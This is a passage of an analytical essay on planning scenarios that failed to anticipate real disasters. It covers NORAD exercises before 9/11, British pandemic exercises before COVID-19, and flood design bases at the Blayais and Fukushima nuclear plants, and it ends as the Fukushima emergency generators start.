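NORAD's most important assumption was that a threatening aircraft would come from abroad, because other assumptions depended on it. If the aircraft had to cross an ocean, NORAD could expect to see it on radar and have time to react. The Northeast sector watched for unknown aircraft approaching the coast. Kara found that its trackers routinely removed flights over land from their screens. Any airliner that took off in the United States and was transmitting its identity was friendly by definition.

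They could expect plenty of time. On 10 September the sector spent 75 minutes of the exercise on an unidentified object that turned out to be a weather balloon. The sector then had to wait more than an hour for authority to intercept a Russian airliner that had strayed off course, according to Kara's *9-11: Exercise Vigilant Guardian; Sep 10*. Events moved much faster the next morning. The times below come from Jones.

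| Flight | Crashed | When the FAA told the Northeast sector |
|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:46 | 8 minutes 33 seconds before |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 11 seconds before |
| American 77 | 9:37 | 3 minutes 46 seconds before, as a missing aircraft |
| United 93 | 10:03 | 3 minutes 49 seconds after |

The official procedure for hijackings would have been slower still. A pilot would report the hijacking by radio or by transmitting a special code. The report would pass through the FAA to its headquarters, then to the Pentagon's command centre and the office of the secretary of defense. Approval would come back through NORAD, and fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and watch. On 11 September, controllers in Boston skipped most of these steps and telephoned NORAD's Northeast sector directly. The Commission judged the procedure "unsuited in every respect" to the attacks.

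The military response to the previous hijacking, in 1993, had worked well enough. A man with a starting pistol hijacked a Lufthansa airliner over Austria and made the pilot fly to New York before surrendering. The pilot stayed at the controls throughout. It took more than six hours to get the first fighters behind the plane, but the flight lasted longer than that. One member of the Northeast sector's staff told Jones that the hijacking was a "very easy scenario" because they practised that kind every week.

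An incident in October 1999 gave a better idea of how little time air defenders might have. Everyone aboard the golfer Payne Stewart's private jet lost consciousness during a flight within the United States, and air defenders learned of it 28 minutes after the pilots' last normal transmission. The 9/11 Commission compared this case with American 11 and calculated that the delay there was 25 minutes. Exercise planners could have applied the 1999 figure to a domestic hijacking and asked how far an airliner flies in 28 minutes.

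Most of the scenarios also had only one hijacked aircraft at a time, which strains the people on the ground less than several do. On 11 September a single controller in New York was handling both American 11 and United 175. While he searched for American 11, United 175's identifying code changed twice, and he didn't notice for several minutes. When a manager tried to report this second hijacking to her superiors, she learned that they were discussing a hijacked aircraft and refused to be disturbed.

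Finally, the scenarios assumed that air defenders could see their target. Airliners carry a transponder, which transmits their identity and altitude to controllers. The hijackers switched it off on three of the four aircraft. Radar could still pick up echoes from these planes, but they had no labels to distinguish them from other traffic. Kara found that the sector's method of interception worked "time after time after time" in exercises, as long as the staff had a definite target. On the morning of the attacks, they ordered two fighters into the air from Massachusetts without knowing where to send them, and the pilots circled off Long Island.

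### The exercise that was already under way

The Vigilant Guardian exercise was still running on 11 September, and its main scenario was a bomber attack from the former Soviet Union. When Boston air traffic controllers telephoned at 8:37 to report a hijacking, the sergeant who answered asked whether it was "real-world or exercise". The recording of the call has encouraged the belief that the exercise crippled the defence.

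Several officers were briefly confused. A reader collected their remarks in a comment on Kara's 2009 article. Major Kevin Nasypany, who commanded the crew on duty and had helped design the day's exercise, said the hijack wasn't due for another hour. Colonel Robert Marr, the sector's commander, at first thought the report was a lively start to the exercise. Kara replied that the tapes contained such comments but that none slowed the work. General Eberhart said it took about thirty seconds to adjust to the real event.

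Thirty seconds may be too low an estimate, because Eberhart had a reason to minimise the delay. But even a much longer delay would have made little difference. The sector ordered two fighter crews to battle stations 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the call. If confusion caused that entire delay, without it the fighters would have taken off at about 8:49 instead of 8:52. American 11 had crashed by then, and nobody had told the sector about United 175.

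The exercise also brought in extra staff, put senior people at their posts at every level of NORAD, and had the sector working twelve-hour shifts. On the recordings, a weapons director wonders what it would have been like on a normal day. The Commission concluded that the extra staff, if anything, sped up the response. There were no simulated aircraft on the screens to mislead them, because the exercise ran as a series of separate events and the last had finished at 4:30 that morning. However, the exercise scenario was about Soviet bombers and had not taught them how to find an airliner over New York State.

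### Whether imagination was what failed

Some readers will accept all this and still think "imagination" is the wrong word, because Clarke and officers at NORAD did imagine an attack on Washington. These readers would attribute the failure to other people's refusal to fund a defence or give anyone the authority to use it.

NORAD once had 26 bases with fighters on alert in the United States, but by 2001 it had seven, each with two aircraft. Jones records that in 1993 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended sharply reducing or abolishing the dedicated air-defence force because the Soviet threat had shrunk. Congress's auditors agreed the following year. The Commission admitted that a costly defence against suicide hijackings would have been "a tough sell" before one had happened, but it still criticised NORAD for never having gathered the intelligence and tried to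 make the case.

Policy was one of the other three failures the Commission described. It found that the Pentagon never received the mission of eliminating al-Qaeda's refuge in Afghanistan, and that officials under two presidents thought an invasion practically inconceivable. Neither president took action over the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* in October 2000. The commissioners linked this to the failure of imagination, reasoning that leaders who had grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill would have considered stronger measures. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than fifty Americans before September 2001. Even Clarke wrote of "hundreds" of dead when he urged the national security adviser, a week before the attacks, to imagine the aftermath of one.

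On capabilities, the Commission found that the FBI could not connect what its field agents knew with national priorities. The FBI's acting director did not hear of Moussaoui's arrest until 11 September, although the head of the CIA had known about it for weeks. On management, the Commission found that nobody took charge of cases that crossed borders. The CIA knew in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa, but it neither put him on a watchlist nor told the FBI. He flew to Los Angeles that month and later became one of the hijackers.

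The objection is right about al-Mihdhar, because putting his name on a watchlist did not require anyone to imagine an aircraft as a weapon. The Commission doubted, however, that a watchlist alone would have stopped the attacks, because al-Qaeda adapted when some of its other recruits failed to get into the country. The objection is also right about Clarke's exercise, where the participants understood the problem but had no mechanism for solving it.

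"Failure of imagination" describes the FAA less well, because the agency's analysts had written down the scenario. But nobody used it to examine what would happen on board, and airlines kept training crews for hijackers who, as a senior American Airlines pilot told Jones, "wanted to come out of the thing alive". The Commission thought any serious study of a suicide hijacking could have led to stronger cockpit doors and different instructions for crews. Such a study could also have started with a cheaper measure, reconsidering who carried cockpit keys. The Commission's notes mention that in 2001 every American Airlines flight attendant had one.

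## One scenario standing for many: pandemic exercises before COVID-19

When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in July 2018, a senior official warned him in a briefing note that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. She estimated 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case" and put the likelihood of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. British officials had also rehearsed their response to a pandemic. Eighteen months after the briefing a pandemic arrived, but a coronavirus caused it. By June 2023, more than 225,000 British deaths had involved COVID-19, according to official figures.

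In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". British officials knew about coronaviruses and had held exercises on them. Part of their mistake was relying on one scenario to stand for many.

### When one scenario can stand for many

A representative scenario is one case that planners choose to stand for a whole class. Planners can't write a separate plan for every virus that might appear, so they write one for influenza and hope it will cover the others. This works only if preparing for the chosen case also prepares an organisation for the rest of the class.

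To check this, a planner can list the capabilities that any case in the class might call for, such as intensive-care beds, mortuary space, vaccines and contact tracers, who find the people an infected person has met. If *qⱼ*(*s*) is the amount of capability *j* that scenario *s* requires, then scenario *r* represents the class when

*qⱼ*(*r*) ≥ *qⱼ*(*s*), for every capability *j* and every scenario *s* in the class.

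Choosing the deadliest case doesn't guarantee this. At the invented hospital, a three-day power cut can stand for a one-day cut, which needs less of the same fuel, but not for a flood, because extra fuel is no use to a generator under water. If even one case needs a lot of something that the representative scenario doesn't call for, the plan won't provide for that case.

Planners can relax the condition slightly if staff could build the missing capability quickly. Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care relied on this reasoning when they described their influenza plans as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

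### How officials chose the reasonable worst case

Before COVID-19, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, part of the Cabinet Office, produced the national risk assessments. It grouped similar risks and described each group with one reasonable worst-case scenario. In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned that people might mistake such a scenario for a prediction.

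The secretariat excluded scenarios from the assessment if their likelihood fell below a minimum. In 2014 and 2016 the minimum was a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019 it was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years.

A coronavirus pandemic should have met these limits easily. Two dangerous new coronaviruses had appeared in people since 2002, first SARS and then MERS. If an official in 2019 had guessed that only one such virus in a hundred would cause a pandemic, two viruses in seventeen years would still have implied a pandemic about once in 850 years, more than a hundred times the required likelihood. Several government departments later called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but Hallett rejected this because of SARS and MERS.

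The likelihood limit therefore doesn't explain the omission. A scenario also had to represent the consequences, and officials assumed that influenza would represent all pandemics. Their second scenario, for new infectious diseases, covered only small outbreaks. The figures for both scenarios and for COVID-19 come from Hallett.

| | Influenza pandemic (2019 scenario) | New infectious disease (2019 scenario) | COVID-19 in the UK |
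|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 32.8 million ill | 2,000 ill | Over 90% of the population infected |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | Over 225,000 by June 2023 |
| Death rate | 2.5% of the ill | 10% of the ill | 0.67–1.18% of the infected |
| Control measures | None assumed | Contact tracing works | Lockdowns, testing, later vaccines |

The last row matters most. The 820,000 deaths might occur if nobody slowed the virus down, and the 200 deaths if contact tracers stopped the outbreak. The department had based its second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which killed 774 of 8,096 known patients worldwide before health workers contained it. If a disease that deadly escaped the tracers and made as many people ill as in the influenza scenario, it would kill about 3.3 million people in Britain.

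The department used the SARS figures despite some warning from experts. In 2013 its Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had called an outbreak of a new disease "likely", but added that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact any further.

### Two plans with a gap between them

Britain published an influenza strategy in 2011 on the premise that containing a new virus, abroad or on arrival, would almost certainly be impossible, and that local measures could not be relied on to "buy time". Healthy people would carry on with normal life as far as possible, and the authorities would cope with the sick and the dead. In the worst case, the authorities would face 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in the first fifteen weeks.

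The health service had specialist units, contact tracing and isolation for dangerous new diseases, but only for small numbers of patients. Four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them. The national risk assessments repeatedly stated that the department had a contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for this plan but received only interim documents from two public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

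A coronavirus pandemic would produce far more patients than the specialist units could treat, and the 2011 influenza strategy had no system for tracing and isolating people on a large scale. The strategy said that officials could adapt it to a disease like SARS, but they would have had to build mass testing, mass contact tracing and quarantine from almost nothing while the virus spread. In 2020 they virtually abandoned the strategy.

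Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. This is a serious objection, since every extra scenario takes up the time of the same few people. But officials could have learned a lot from just one more, a pandemic with no vaccine or antiviral drug in which contact tracing might work. Even a short discussion of it would have led them to ask who would do the tracing.

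### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, Britain's largest pandemic rehearsal of the decade, took place on 18–20 October 2016. Planning had begun in 2014, but the organisers postponed the exercise because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. More than 950 people took part, from the Department of Health, twelve other government departments, the devolved administrations, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and other local bodies. Most of England's forums, which number about forty, did not take part.

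Public Health England set the exercise in the seventh week of Britain's response to an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine but had not received it. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

The organisers found that the command structures for a response were sound, but that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some of the plans and organisations mentioned in the 2011 strategy no longer existed. Some existing organisations had no written plan and relied on what their staff remembered of swine flu in 2009, and those staff were leaving. Some participants had finished their plans only in the months before the exercise, so nobody had trained to use them.

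Under a proposal known as reverse triage, hospitals would move patients into social care to free up beds. Local responders doubted that social care could look after them. Participants also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment across the population without considering how the public might react. The organisers drew four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons.

### What happened before week seven

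A response to pandemic influenza had five phases: detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. Cygnus concentrated on treatment and escalation, which was reasonable for an exercise about hospitals, prisons and mortuaries under extreme pressure. Participants could still discuss measures to slow transmission, but by week seven the virus was everywhere, so nobody had to decide whether to screen travellers, quarantine contacts or expand testing while there were still few cases.

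The dates of the real pandemic give an idea of what this left out. Britain confirmed its first COVID-19 cases on 31 January 2020, so week seven, counted from that day, began on 13 March. The government had stopped community testing the day before, and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, in week eight. The comparison is rough because an official response may begin before the first domestic case. Even so, an official who had taken part in Cygnus would have practised very few of the decisions the government faced in February 2020.

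### Exercise Alice and the other rehearsals

Eight months before Cygnus, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of people diagnosed with it. In the scenario for Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016, three patients arrived in hospital with the disease. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts, which is large for MERS but tiny compared with a pandemic.

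The participants asked how South Korea had dealt with its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether Britain should isolate people in hotels, whether it had the legal power to do so, and whether asking people to stay at home would be enough. They drew up twelve actions, which included developing a test for the virus, with a plan to increase capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

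The Department of Health never assigned these actions to anyone. It later carried out some of them in part, but it did not produce the briefing paper or plan for quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn that Alice had taken place until 2022.

Hallett's timeline lists thirteen main British exercises from 2003 to 2018, counting Wales's own 2014 Cygnus exercise separately. It gives no disease for one of them, Broad Street, and the other twelve are below.

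| Disease | Exercises | Pandemic scale? |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | Shipshape (England and Wales, 2003), Goliath (Northern Ireland, 2003), Bennachie (Scotland, 2004) | No |
| Influenza | Winter Willow (UK, 2007), Taliesin (Wales, 2009), Cygnus (Wales, 2014), Silver Swan (Scotland, 2016), Cygnus (UK, 2016), Pica (UK, 2018) | Yes |
| Ebola | Surge exercise (England, 2015) | No |
| MERS | Alice (England, 2016), Iris (Scotland, 2018) | No |

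British officials held five exercises about coronaviruses, almost as many as about influenza. But the only pandemics they rehearsed were influenza pandemics, so they never practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Participants in the Goliath exercise had noticed part of this problem in 2003, when they asked for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread of a virus.

Alice matched COVID-19 in the type of virus and the measures that might stop it, and Cygnus matched it better in scale. According to Hallett, nobody at the department or Public Health England put the two together and asked how to slow or stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

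### Whether Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

Hallett accepts in the report that influenza "was – and remains – the greatest risk", and finds it rational to have had scenarios for both influenza and a small outbreak like SARS. She criticises officials for leaving out everything else. She does not argue that they should have planned for a coronavirus instead of influenza, although the verdict suggests this if taken literally.

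The phrase also wrongly implies that Britain was ready for influenza. Cygnus had shown that it wasn't. In a severe influenza pandemic in 2020, Britain would have had the same shortages in social care and lacked the same plans.

Hancock, who had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, instead blamed the "flawed doctrine" that a pandemic's spread was inevitable. He told the inquiry that this was a much bigger mistake than targeting influenza rather than a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

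The doctrine is hard to separate from the choice of influenza. People with influenza usually infect others within a few days, so tracers have little time to find the contacts, and a planner who thinks mainly about influenza has good reason to doubt that tracing will work. SARS patients rarely spread the disease before they felt ill, which gave tracers a much better chance. With COVID-19, as with influenza, many infected people had no symptoms, but there was no vaccine or proven drug at the start. Even a much larger version of the SARS response might not have contained it.

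But planning for influenza could have included prevention. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the influenza risk after Cygnus. They agreed that the government should consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow the virus, examine pandemics with different characteristics, and look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to improve the country's plans, but left all three ideas out of its work programme.

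### The wrong scenario and the unfinished work

The board was supposed to finish its work by early 2018. It did some useful work, including a draft bill that became a basis for the emergency Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But by April 2018 the deadline had slipped by a year. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministers' committee above it never met after February 2017.

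In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete across the UK. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* likewise reports that eight had been completed. Scotland kept its own list, on which eight were incomplete when the pandemic struck.

Several officials and ministers blamed the unfinished pandemic plans on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, replied that Yellowhammer had made the government "match fit", since it had recruited about 15,000 people who could move to the pandemic response. Both could be true, because extra staff can help in an emergency even if the plans are unfinished. But Yellowhammer can't fully explain the delay, because the work was already late.

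If officials had completed all 22 lessons on time, social care would probably have been better able to take patients from hospitals. That ability mattered a great deal in March and April 2020, when English hospitals discharged thousands of people into care homes. Local planners would also have had clearer guidance and better arrangements for the dead. These improvements would have helped in an influenza pandemic too, so the harm from lacking them came from inaction rather than from the wrong scenario.

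Carrying out the lessons of Exercise Cygnus would not have given Britain a system of mass testing and tracing, because the exercise began too late in its imagined pandemic to show the need for one. Public Health England had never planned to test on that scale. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the inquiry that "large scale" in its plans for dangerous new diseases meant a few hundred cases. The Treasury also had not prepared a way to support people through months at home. The harm from these gaps was due mainly to the choice of scenarios.

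A better scenario would probably have done little good without better follow-up. Alice gives some evidence of this, since it raised the right questions about testing and quarantine, but the department made no one responsible for the actions that came out of it. A larger exercise might have attracted more attention from ministers, but Cygnus did attract their attention, and most of its lessons had still not been fully acted on.

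Nobody can say how many deaths each of the two failures caused. South Korea and Taiwan, which had learned from MERS and SARS, expanded testing and isolated contacts quickly in early 2020. BBC News reports Hunt's view that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from East Asia. Hunt was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, so he was partly criticising his own record, which makes the remark more credible. But South Korea and Taiwan also differed from Britain in their borders, their laws and the public's memory of earlier outbreaks, so their success can't show exactly how many British lives better planning would have saved.

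### Three American exercises

American exercises in the same period used a wider range of diseases. In May 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a one-day tabletop exercise in Washington called Clade X. Former officials and other public figures played the president's advisers as a genetically engineered virus spread. The virus was related to parainfluenza, which is not a type of influenza despite its name. In the scenario, with no vaccine available, it killed about 150 million people worldwide within twenty months.

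In October 2019 the same centre held Event 201 in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Its scenario was a new coronavirus that spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in eighteen months. People with mild symptoms could pass it on, which made it harder to contain than SARS. The players came mostly from business, government and public health, and they discussed travel, trade, the economy and false information. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about two months later, a coincidence that led some people to claim the organisers had predicted or even planned the pandemic.

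The US government ran its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed the response to an influenza pandemic with other federal agencies, twelve states and many local bodies. In the scenario, travellers brought a new virus from China to Chicago, and the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. A draft report in October 2019 described confusion about which agency was in charge, and shortages of protective equipment and other supplies that the country could not quickly make for itself.

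Event 201's scenario matched the virus most closely, but neither its organisers nor its players could order masks or expand laboratories for America's pandemic response. Crimson Contagion involved people who could, and its findings on supplies and leadership also applied to a coronavirus, so influenza was a good representative scenario for testing those areas. The findings came only a few months before the pandemic, which left very little time to act on them, whereas Britain had more than three years after Cygnus.

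### Exercise Pegasus

Britain held another national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It involved every government department, the devolved governments, local resilience forums and outside organisations. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, according to the ministerial statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025).

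The organisers of Pegasus corrected the most obvious limitation of Cygnus, which had skipped the early decisions in a pandemic. They devoted 18 September to the emergence of the virus, 9 October to containment and 30 October to mitigation, and planned a separate exercise on recovery for 2026. The disease was neither influenza nor a coronavirus, so participants could not simply repeat what they had done in 2020.

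Pegasus still involved a single disease. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) states that the learning will apply "across a range of diseases and modes of transmission". Officials once made a similar claim for influenza. It is more plausible this time, because a response that begins with emergence and containment calls for more of the capabilities that other diseases might require. To check the claim, someone would still have to identify what each of those diseases would need that Pegasus did not test. An infection spread through sex or blood, for example, would need different contact tracing and public advice.

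Some problems had already appeared in Exercise Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that feedback from 17 local resilience forums included complaints about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Local responders had raised similar concerns during Cygnus nine years earlier.

In March 2026 the government published a pandemic strategy to replace the influenza strategy of 2011. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that the new strategy came with about £1 billion of investment in health protection and drew on early findings from Pegasus. VODG's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) reports that a disability organisation that took part in the exercise also contributed to the strategy. This is an improvement on the earlier exercises. The inquiry's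 experts on health inequality examined documents from twelve of them and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

Hallett recommended that governments publish the findings of every such exercise within three months of its completion, and an action plan with specific steps within six months. With a public plan, a council or care-home operator could see which actions were overdue and complain before the next pandemic. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, as a result of another organisation's legal action.

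## The design basis and floods beyond it: Blayais and Fukushima

British officials could abandon their influenza strategy when a different virus arrived, though they were late in replacing it. The owner of a nuclear power station has less room to improvise, because the station was built for a chosen scenario, which determined the height of the sea wall and the floor on which the emergency generators stand.

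A plant's design basis is the set of events it must withstand, with a maximum severity for each. A beyond-design-basis event either exceeds one of those severities or is of a kind that the set leaves out. For example, a flood one metre above the design level is beyond the design basis, and so is a volcanic eruption if the designers never considered volcanoes.

Such an event need not cause an accident, because engineers usually build in some margin. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) lists four plants, in France, India, Japan and the United States, where a flood or earthquake exceeded the design basis between 1999 and 2011. All the reactors that were running shut down safely.

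The danger is greatest where there is a cliff-edge effect, meaning that the outcome suddenly becomes much worse when a hazard slightly exceeds a limit. The invented hospital running out of fuel is one example. Floods easily create such effects. Water that stops a centimetre below a doorstep does no harm indoors, but a few centimetres more can fill the basement.

### Records and probabilities

An engineer can set the design flood at the largest flood on record, perhaps plus a margin. This method is easy to explain, but it doesn't give the probability of a larger flood, and its result depends on the length of the record. A 50-year record has about a 95 per cent chance of containing no flood above the "1,000-year" level, which floods exceed once every 1,000 years on average.

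Alternatively, the engineer can choose an annual probability and estimate the water level that goes with it. If *p* is the chance that a flood exceeds the level in any one year, the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 1,000-year level, *p* is 0.001, which gives:

- one plant over a 40-year life: 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039, or about 4 per cent
- at least one of ten independent sites over the same 40 years: 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about 33 per cent

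A standard that seems very cautious for one plant therefore has about a one in three chance of being exceeded at at least one of ten plants in a country. With a 10,000-year level, the chance for the ten sites falls to about 4 per cent.

The sites are not independent, since one storm or tsunami can reach several. If they tend to flood together, the chance that at least one floods is below 33 per cent, but the chance that several flood at once is higher. The flooded sites would all need the same national emergency teams.

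The probability usually comes from the same short records. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) describes the method for French coastal sites. Engineers subtract the predicted tide from the measured sea level to get the surge, which is caused mainly by storms. They fit a curve to the largest surges and extend it to the 1,000-year value. Before France adopted its flood rule in 1984, experts warned that the available data could not support estimates of rarer surges. The rule therefore added the 1,000-year surge to the highest astronomical tide. That combination is rarer than once in 1,000 years, but nobody calculated how much rarer.

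### The storm at Blayais

In the last days of 1999, staff at the Blayais nuclear plant, on the Gironde estuary north of Bordeaux, were on alert for millennium computer failures when a storm flooded the plant, according to France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN (2023). The storm arrived on the evening of 27 December with winds of 180 to 200 kilometres an hour. Three of the four reactors were at full power.

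The ground around the reactor buildings was 4.5 metres above the reference sea level. The dyke protecting it was 5.2 metres high on the estuary side and 4.75 metres on the others. The storm raised the water level in the estuary and drove waves of 1.5 to 2 metres across it, and from about 9.30 p.m. the waves washed over the dyke. Flood water and fallen trees blocked the roads, so nobody could reach the site until about 2 a.m.

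Roughly 100,000 cubic metres of water flooded the area around units 1 and 2. The water was only about 30 centimetres deep at the north-west corner of the site, but it ran into cable trenches, whose covers were not watertight, and from there into underground galleries. In unit 1 it burst open a fire door and spread through the electrical building.

Unit 1 lost one of its two sets of service-water pumps, which carry heat away from the plant. The other set kept working, and any one of its pumps could do the whole job. In both units, floodwater also reached the pumps that would inject cooling water into the reactor or spray the containment building after a pipe break, and EDF, the plant's owner, considered them all unavailable, though no pipe broke that night. The storm had also cut some of the power lines from the grid, and diesel generators took over at units 2 and 4, according to *Why was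 Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021).

EDF already knew from a review in the late 1990s that the dyke was too low, and planned to raise it to 5.7 metres in 2002. Like the planners of Hurricane Pam, the company had identified a gap but not yet closed it. But the extra half-metre might not have kept out two-metre waves, and the design calculation had not included waves on top of high water in the estuary.

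The wind that piles up water in a storm surge also makes large waves, so the two tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, leaving out the combination would make some sense, because a 1,000-year surge and 100-year waves would occur in the same year only once in 100,000 years, and in the same hour far less often. An engineer who multiplies the two probabilities as if they were unrelated can make a fairly likely combination look almost impossible.

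### How France changed its method

After the flood, EDF and the French authorities made a new list of everything that might flood a nuclear site, whether or not it was likely in France. They removed what geography ruled out and merged similar causes, leaving thirteen causes. The 1984 rule had covered five of them: river floods, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. The eight additions included wind-driven waves, heavy rain on the site, rising groundwater and burst tanks or pipes.

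They then listed 21 hazards, some with a single cause and others with several at once. They chose the combinations mainly based on which causes depend on each other. A coastal plant now had to consider 100-year waves on top of its full design water level, because one storm can produce both. A river plant had to consider the waves on top of a somewhat lower flood, because high water and high wind are less closely related there. Experts made these choices by judgement, without calculating a probability for each combination.

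The review found that ten of France's nineteen sites were at risk of water covering the ground around their reactors. At every site, debris could block the cooling-water intakes of several reactors at once. A flood on the Rhône in December 2003 carried a lot of debris towards the intakes along that river. EDF sealed the lower parts of the buildings that contain safety equipment and wrote procedures for emergencies affecting several reactors at an isolated site.

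In 2013 the nuclear safety authority (ASN, 2013) replaced the 1984 rule with a guide that took eight years to prepare. ASN now adds a margin to the 1,000-year surge, because a few recorded storms lie far above the curve that fits the rest. The guide describes eleven reference floods, each intended to have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year. IRSN's *Guide pour la protection des installations nucléaires de base contre les inondations* (2012) calls this target an order of magnitude, which seems right because the figure still depends on decades of data and a good deal of judgement.

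### Fukushima's changing tsunami

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) several times changed its estimate of the largest tsunami that could hit Fukushima Daiichi. The earlier heights below come mainly from TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*. The 15.7-metre figure comes from Okuyama, in *TEPCO and its governance*, and the 2011 figures come from Acton and Hibbs.

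| Date | Source of the height | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Tsunami from the 1960 Chile earthquake | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' new method | 5.4–5.7 |
| Spring 2008 | Trial calculation for an earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 |
| 11 March 2011 | Actual flood around the main buildings | 14–15 in many areas, over 17 in places |

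The original figure was the height of a single tsunami that had reached the Fukushima coast a few years before TEPCO applied to build. TEPCO put the seawater pumps on ground 4 metres above the sea and the main buildings at 10 metres.

The 2002 method, developed by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, relied on the largest recorded tsunamis, with some allowance for uncertainty. For Fukushima, it assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would start directly offshore. According to TEPCO's timeline, this was because no tsunami was known to have started there, so there was no model of one. TEPCO says it raised pumps and made buildings more watertight in response to the new height. According to Acton and Hibbs, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, neither reviewed the analysis nor updated the plant's licensing documents.

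In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion challenged the assumption. It concluded in its long-term evaluation that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's contractor calculated that such an earthquake would produce a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the plant.

Other evidence came from the tsunami that followed the Jogan earthquake of 869. Geologists had found sand that it carried inland, and traces of older tsunamis suggested that one like it struck about every thousand years. By the arithmetic above, a plant would have about a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one in forty years. In June 2009 an expert on a government panel asked why TEPCO's safety report did not mention the Jogan tsunami. By Miyasaka's account, TEPCO called the tsunami a topic for research, and the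 regulator's staff promised that the final report would deal with it.

Acton and Hibbs linked the 2008 figure of 15.7 metres to the Jogan earthquake, but Okuyama traces it to the government's evaluation, and TEPCO's timeline shows separate calculations for the two. TEPCO thus had two lines of evidence that its design height was too low.

### What TEPCO did with 15.7 metres

TEPCO's tsunami specialists took the calculation seriously and began to study a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July 2008 they met Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the government's evaluation, and to keep the existing design height until the results came. Makoto Takao, one of the specialists, later told a court that he "lost heart". Toshiaki Sakai, his manager, saw the decision as buying time.

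Okuyama bases this account on testimony from the trials that followed. Witnesses may remember themselves as more far-sighted than they were, but internal documents and emails from 2008 and 2009 support much of the account. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager who had thought it unrealistic to build for such a height, told prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for disregarding the figure.

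Seeking outside advice on a startling number was reasonable, but doing so little in the meantime caused harm. In July 2009 the specialists proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami protection. Sakai consulted the manager responsible for the earthquake safety of equipment, who asked how they could take a problem to busy manufacturers without a settled water level. Sakai agreed, and nothing came of the proposal. Engineers need a design height for a sea wall, but they can seal a doorway or move a spare battery uphill without knowing whether the water will reach 12 metres or 16.

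TEPCO reported the risk of a tsunami above 10 metres to the regulator on 7 March 2011. The tsunami came four days later.

### One flood and many failures

The earthquake of 11 March had a magnitude of 9.0. It cut all six power lines to the plant, and the three reactors that were running shut down automatically. Their fuel still produced heat and needed cooling. The emergency diesel generators started, as designed.

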